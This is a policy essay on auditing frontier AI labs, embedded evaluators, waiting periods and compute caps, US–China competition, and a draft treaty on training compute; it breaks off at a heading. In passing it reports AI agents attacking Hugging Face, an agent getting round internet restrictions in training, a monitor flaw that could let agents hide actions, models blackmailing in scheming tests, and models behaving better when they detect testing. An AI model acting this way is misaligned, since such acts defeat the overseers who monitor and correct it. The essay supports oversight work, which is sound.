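Amodei went further in November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with limits on the speed of development. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block a model's training as well as its deployment if its safeguards did not match its capabilities.

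| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the examiner | Is an outside examination compulsory? | Can anyone block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission, for its own investigations | Only when the Commission orders one | Yes, in the EU market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | The developer, under independence rules | Yes, every year | No, civil penalties only |
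| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | The developer, from bodies the state designates | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | The client, from a state register | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer | No | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Not law | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Yes | Yes |

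### Embedded evaluators: what the companies promised

A yearly audit is a poor fit for companies that release several models a year and change their systems every week. An alternative is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

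The comparison with banking makes AI audits look slightly stronger than they are. Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, while a company that invites evaluators can set the terms and withdraw the invitation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a difficulty because the way a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the cause of the model's bad behaviour.

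### What access Anthropic has given

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, without revealing the missing information.

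Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier, still under development, would give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises the question of how strictly it interprets this requirement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic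 for its survival, but it has a partnership to protect. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the laboratory, and Congress reached a similar view about accountants after Enron.

### What access OpenAI has given

OpenAI tried the idea between 21 July and 11 August 2026, before Altman's promise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received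 a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which staff they may interview |
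| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

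The details of an assessor's terms can affect what it reports, as in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are much better than giving OpenAI a veto, but readers may not learn what the engineer said.

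In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Assessors will probably hear from fewer worried employees if they need OpenAI's permission to speak to them.

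Employees may also be reluctant because they fear what might happen to them if they speak too freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reports, but other staff now have to consider the risk whichever account is right.

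OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. The most important criticism, made by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which was the main task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord asks for much less, and the programme may well satisfy it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the original idea, although Anthropic chose the evaluator and decided what it may see.

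### How good are the tests?

Even an honest auditor with full access would have to use immature methods. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which researchers invent a situation and see whether a model secretly works against the people in charge. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that researchers often exaggerated what the results meant. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair. The researchers set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the models' other options until it happened. They reasonably defend this as a way to learn what a model might do under pressure, but an auditor needs to know how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

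Rare failures are hard to measure by testing. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, the chance that an auditor sees nothing wrong in 1,000 tests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90 per cent

If a model fails at one task in 10,000, a company that gives it a million tasks a day would get about 100 failures a day. An auditor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching even one failure, assuming the tests resemble the real tasks. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Logs of a model's real use help with both problems, which is a strong reason to give auditors access to records.

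### Too little time and too few auditors

Reading those records takes a lot of time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face initially got two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and admitted that the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. More powerful agents may eventually read the logs better, but an auditor who relies on them has to trust a system similar to the one being audited.

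METR's reviews also tend to arrive late. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report in May, and the same section of the August report on 5 November. But its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. An evaluator can test a finished model quickly, but a careful review of a company's whole argument seems to take two or three months. A law that required such a review before release would delay releases by roughly that long unless evaluators could start during training.

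Few people are available to do either job. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and METR works on both Anthropic and OpenAI. Assigning auditors at random would help little with only three or four qualified auditors, all of whom know the companies well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Krell is right if an audit has to cover everything, but six people can still check a random sample of decisions, provided that they draw the sample themselves and the company doesn't know in advance what it will contain.

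The shortage of auditors should ease if laws create steady demand for them, as they did for accountants. But most people who could do this work can earn much more at the companies they would audit. Compulsory audits might also favour the largest developers, which can most easily afford them.

### Do audits without enforcement only reassure?

Critics of the voluntary schemes worry that an audit will make the public feel safer without changing what companies do. thezvi supports audits but sees nothing yet that makes them enforceable, and doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a cynical company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its working policy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors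 and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules.

Defenders can reply that audits have already changed some things. OpenAI said that after the July review it fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony in September on AI agent incidents, so its investigations also inform legislators. Amodei argues that a promise to slow down is worth little unless an outsider can verify it. Auditors also need practice before their findings have legal force, and they can reasonably get it while audits are voluntary.

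The evidence from Gujarat supports the critics on the main point. Factories there cut their emissions after honest audits, but the reports went to a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes a second trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected a random group of factories much more often. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator kept its severe penalties for extreme polluters, so most other factories had little to fear from another inspection. A company that knows an auditor's report will lead to nothing worse than bad publicity has similarly little to fear.

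Officials could use a power to block models to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour. Amodei would restrict the power to the four named risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. Others think blocking individual models is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Officials enforcing such a ban would still need someone to test which systems it covered.

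The stage at which the power applies matters as much as who holds it. Laws modelled on aviation focus on release, because an aircraft in a hangar endangers few people. METR argued in January 2025 that an AI model can be dangerous before release, since thieves may steal it and the developer's own staff may use it carelessly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests. A regulator that could only refuse permission to sell a model would have had no chance to stop them.

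## Ways to slow development within one country

A government that wants to act before a model's release could stop all frontier training or only limit the size of training runs. It could instead allow any training but delay the model's release or its use in building its successor. Or it could wait to intervene until a model passes some dangerous level of capability. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies proposed several of these measures, and the companies tried a few on themselves.

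### Five instruments

| Instrument | What it limits | What triggers it | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All frontier training | An order or an agreed date | Activity at large data centres, inspections |
| Cap on training compute | The size of a training run | FLOP above the limit | Cloud and chip records, developers' reports |
| Delay before release | Public access to a model | A finished model | Directly, because releases are public |
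| Waiting period | Use of a new model in research on its successor | A model much more capable than the last one | Internal logs, embedded evaluators |
| Capability block | Training, internal use or release | Test results above a threshold, without matching safeguards | Tests and audits |

A full pause is the easiest option to announce, but it also stops safety research that needs stronger models. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ends. Common Dreams quotes Amodei calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone, which would remove his fear about authoritarian states.

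A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, just as a compute threshold does. A delay before release is simple to check, since no company can secretly sell a model to millions of people. But the company can still use the model internally during the delay. Officials might get six more months to prepare for one model while its developer uses it to build a more dangerous one.

A waiting period is meant to prevent exactly this. Suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as they could with the previous one. If they have to wait w days before using it, its successor arrives later by

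extra time = w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the work would have taken at least w days at the old speed.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait slows development only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, but much more once AI does most of the research. If a successor would take 120 days at the old speed, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to 12 days. With a 90-day wait it would take 93, because the first 90 days of work would happen at the old speed and the remaining 30 days' worth would take 3. However capable the models became, if each one helped to build the next, only about four could be built a year. This is why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the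 chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

The waiting period is also the hardest of the five to check from outside, because it forbids ordinary work inside a laboratory. Officials would have to decide which models are different enough to start the waiting period, and whether researchers may train the next model on text that the new one wrote. They would also have to separate safety research, which Amodei would exempt, from research that makes models more capable. The two may be hard to separate, because concrete progress in alignment has generally been closely tied to general progress in AI, according to *An Alien Mind* by Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist. Training on human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and also made them useful products.

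A capability block targets the danger most directly, and it doesn't restrict harmless models, however much compute they used. But it depends on tests that can detect the dangerous capability, and someone must decide beforehand which safeguards are enough.

### Proposals from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify when or how anyone should use those tools to slow development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good answer.

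Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. In his view, the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI.

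Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. ANI's report of the essay lists three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between states. Altman agreed within days. In Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he explains that pacing means accepting slower progress than the company could achieve, but not stopping. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a written argument that a step is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He thought companies could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

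Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlined five principles for legislation, two of which directly concern the pace of development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, summarises both.

- A waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" would apply before a significantly more capable model could help to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
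- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, and block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without those safeguards. Amodei suggests CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and prefers this method to compute caps.

The power to block in the November version would not depend on an imminent danger, unlike in the draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the draft let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and the department had to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An agency that had to prove an imminent disaster could rarely act early enough to control the pace of development. The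 November version is better, but Tech Trenches says its speed limit has no bill text and no sponsor. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says a law may be more likely under the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but that President Trump could veto it.

### OpenAI's measure of progress

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, under the names of Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes two principles in it. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

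OpenAI considers perplexity the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that actually came next

If a model gives the next three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

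Perplexity has advantages as a legal trigger. Developers already calculate it throughout training, so a regulator could watch a model approach a threshold instead of testing it afterwards. It also captures improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But perplexities are comparable only if every developer uses the same test text and adjusts for how its model splits words into fragments. A model that saw the test text during training will also score too well. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model gains in later training, so two models might predict text equally well even though only one can break into a computer network.

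OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, can do more without writing out their reasoning. That would explain why OpenAI chose perplexity, which tracks the improvement in pretraining that makes monitoring harder. However, Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's essay gives no number for any threshold, no timetable and no enforcer.

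OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more precise. It defines a Critical level of self-improvement, at which the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that for several months. The speed test would trigger a halt late, because after three months at that rate developers would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

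### Acting only past a threshold

IFP accepts the letter's argument in part. It finds decent evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic thinks capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

IFP therefore proposes conditional pacing. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Only when research passed its threshold would the government give companies incentives to move chips and staff out of it and into either serving customers and developing applications, or making further automation safer.

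This could appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never accelerate its own development loses almost nothing by agreeing to a threshold they expect no one to reach. It also reduces the cost of slowing down, because chips that serve customers earn money. But companies can spend that money on more chips, which would add to the overhang if the government later lifted the limits.

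For now, IFP recommends only preparatory measures that focus on irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, help even if the risks turn out to be small, don't penalise the cautious and create no agency that officials are likely to misuse. One of its 23 recommendations is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Amodei would start now with a waiting period. IFP's approach avoids making sacrifices to prevent a danger that may not arrive, but nobody has yet set its thresholds, and IFP itself asks how much time policymakers would have to decide if progress remains exponential. A short waiting period fits fairly well with this approach, since its drawbacks are so small until AI contributes heavily to research.

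### What OpenAI and Anthropic actually stopped

| Action | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Safety and security work, and less capable models |
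| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Safety, alignment and security research, and all work with older models |

OpenAI's August pause, described in its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), followed the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects after the attack so that engineers could work on its defences. The September pause was broader, and the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got round internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, a judgement it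 left to itself.

Both pauses were responses to something that had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic describes its delay as proactive. In Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei says the delay is meant to improve the model's security and alignment, and that he will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

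Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a substantial part of the few months that usually separate American developers. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will let the company recover some of that time, though far from all of it. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. Its head of product management for research told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

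Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that no one publishes a log showing whether the company observes the 14 days. The one piece of supporting evidence it finds is Anthropic's prospectus for investors, filed on 26 October, which already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's staff inside the company could in principle check the 14-day rule, but Anthropic has not announced that they will have that task.

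### Why one company's restraint is unstable

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pace their development or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow development ("pace") or race. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, because racing wins it B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, even if each company can watch the other, unless someone punishes the one that breaks it. A legal penalty of 2 for racing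 would reduce the payoffs from racing to 2 and −1, and both companies would then pace.

The executives describe their situation a little differently. If they think racing could end in disaster, racing against a competitor that paces might be worth only 2 to them, less than the 3 they get if both pace. Then neither has a reason to race as long as it expects the other to pace, and good evidence about what the other is doing may be enough to keep both pacing. In this more hopeful case, embedded evaluators would be valuable even without penalties.

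An agreement to slow down is harder to trust when more companies are involved. If a developer has five American competitors and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, the chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Companies also disagree about whether slowing down is a good idea. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told companies to police themselves without a cartel.

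Competition affects the companies' written policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *What's Happening Now* (2026) describes the new policy as a commitment to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, which leaves Anthropic much less constrained than before. According to Scientific American, in June Anthropic discussed a coordinated slowdown or pause, but said it would hold only if the industry's leading laboratories took part.

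OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause in its section on marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, it has to announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions should prevent a full race to the bottom, but the least careful competitor can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

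Such clauses are reasonable for a company that expects to lose its influence if it falls behind. They also make its promises weakest when competition is most intense. Anthropic's 14-day rule is less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, roughly as one would expect from the payoff table.

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence to the contrary, since both companies gave up time while their competitors continued. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. Voluntary restraint for a few weeks or months seems possible, even if commercial motives may have contributed, but nobody has yet shown that a company will keep it up after falling behind.

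### Would China overtake?

A national law could solve the problem between American companies but leave it unsolved between countries. Hot Air considers pacing impossible because Chinese developers would not obey an American law. The most useful reply is ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown, which compares the competition to a cycling race in which the second rider saves energy by sheltering behind the first. Chinese developers similarly save effort by copying what has already worked, and a slower leader gives them less to copy.

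The analysis covers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies limit what goes into development, such as their compute or their use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute slows progress less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, halving a developer's compute sets it back a little over three months, compared with an average lead of about seven months.

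That estimate is for a single cut, after which compute growth returns to its old rate. A freeze would use up more of the lead. If each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms become a little over three times as efficient, compute accounts for about 54 per cent of progress. American developers with frozen compute would then fall about 0.54 months further behind their old path every month, and a seven-month lead would last about 13 months if China's pace didn't change. The lead would run out sooner if a lack of compute for experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

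In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building models but release them later. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and the Americans hold each model for an extra six months, the Chinese go about six months without new models to learn from. The real gap in capabilities would probably survive and might grow. The gap between products on sale would at first shrink from seven months to about one, until the shortage of new American models slowed the Chinese down. American companies would lose some business in that period, though the writer doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. He also concedes that a release delay is not really pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

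These conclusions rest on several assumptions.

- Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and cannot replace what they learn from them. The estimate of how much they gain from distillation has little evidence behind it.
- American companies keep their unreleased models and methods secret. A stolen model would give a follower everything at once.
- Chip controls continue to limit Chinese compute, and Beijing doesn't respond to an American slowdown by spending far more.
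- Compute keeps producing capability at about the same rate as in the past.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and it leads to the strongest counter-argument. The historical figures come from years when people did most of the research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI. If a law removed all of that help, the pace would fall by 40 per cent, from twice the earlier rate to 1.2 times. A Chinese developer moving at Anthropic's present speed would then close a seven-month gap in about a year and a half.

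A waiting period would remove much less than that, because older models could still help, but the loss would recur with every generation. If each new model made research twice as fast as the last, a 90-day wait would delay developers by 45 days each time, and five generations would use up a seven-month lead. If each made it only 1.2 times as fast, using up the lead would take 14 generations. The wait therefore causes little delay at present but would cause much more if recursive self-improvement began. A Chinese developer with an equally good model and no waiting period could then build its successor while the Americans were still waiting.

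The main reply is that automated research also needs compute for experiments, and American laboratories have far more of it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster. Amodei adds that the United States has other ways to slow China, mainly the chip bills in Congress. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months.

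On this evidence, a waiting period of two or three months seems unlikely to lose the country its lead over China, and so does a single moderate cut in compute. A freeze lasting more than a year probably would lose the lead unless China slowed down too. The main uncertainty is how quickly AI will speed up its own development, so a law would need to let the agency shorten the wait as well as lengthen it. But that flexibility would give companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress whenever they wanted the limit lifted.

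## Agreements between rival states and their verification

If China accepted the same limits as the United States, American companies could slow down without letting a rival catch up. But neither government trusts the other, so each would want verification, meaning ways to check that the other is keeping to the agreement. Each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what its large clusters are computing, and whether its researchers have stopped any work the agreement forbids.

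*How to Catch a GPU* divides hardware control into three problems. The parties must prevent anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, detect chips already outside it, and keep control of chips inside it, for example by preventing forbidden training runs in monitored buildings. The eight proposals it compares concentrate on the monitored buildings and cover the other two problems in less detail. Forbidden research is a further difficulty, because satellite images cannot reveal a new idea.

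### A draft treaty

One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and the main limits would apply to training compute.

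| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

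These limits are very strict. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the maximum, and DeepSeek-V3 about three times. The draft sets the maximum low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of FLOP. Other proposals would start their bans at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so even people who favour a treaty disagree by as much as a factor of 1,000.

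Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that it declares to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. It would also make illegal training on small clusters very slow. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would prohibit owners from combining small clusters over fast connections to avoid the limit. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

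Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could veto its decisions. The veto makes the treaty more acceptable to both countries but could weaken enforcement. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, so either country appears able to block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

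Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that don't join, and could "disrupt" a project that came close to superintelligence. That wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues want worldwide coverage because they expect a Chinese company to catch up after only about six months if the United States pauses alone, and someone else to catch up after perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China pause together.

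They admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign any of this, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI work more transparent, then adding stricter controls as political support grows. The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Development might then continue in a single project under worldwide monitoring.

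These conditions are sensible but vague, and it isn't clear who would decide that experts agreed. A country that expected to gain from ending the halt would have reason to declare the conditions met early, and its rival would have reason to keep disagreeing.

### Finding chips and watching them

New chips are the easiest part of the problem, since inspectors could track them from the few factories that make them, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

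Inside a monitored building, inspectors can also stay on site, install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to check the result. Controls built into the chips could eventually reduce the need for visits. If inspectors still can't tell what a cluster is doing, the coalition can have the cluster's power cut off. A shutdown would be expensive for the owner, but having that option means the treaty doesn't depend entirely on verification methods that engineers have yet to perfect.

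Existing chips outside the system are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that after further tracing, about a million would remain unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small, legitimate owners. The table shows, for sites of different sizes, what outsiders can see and how long the site would need to break MIRI's limit.

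| Size of site in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | A very large facility that would be difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Large cooling equipment, visible from space, and about 10 megawatts of electricity use |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 289 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

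In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A country could make a site harder to detect by disguising the cooling equipment or putting the chips inside an ordinary factory. Inspectors then couldn't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than public research indicates, but outsiders don't know how much better.

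Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. A secret site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but it would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments could therefore verify a ban on only the very largest training runs much more reliably than a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference will shrink as algorithms improve.

### Checking that research has stopped

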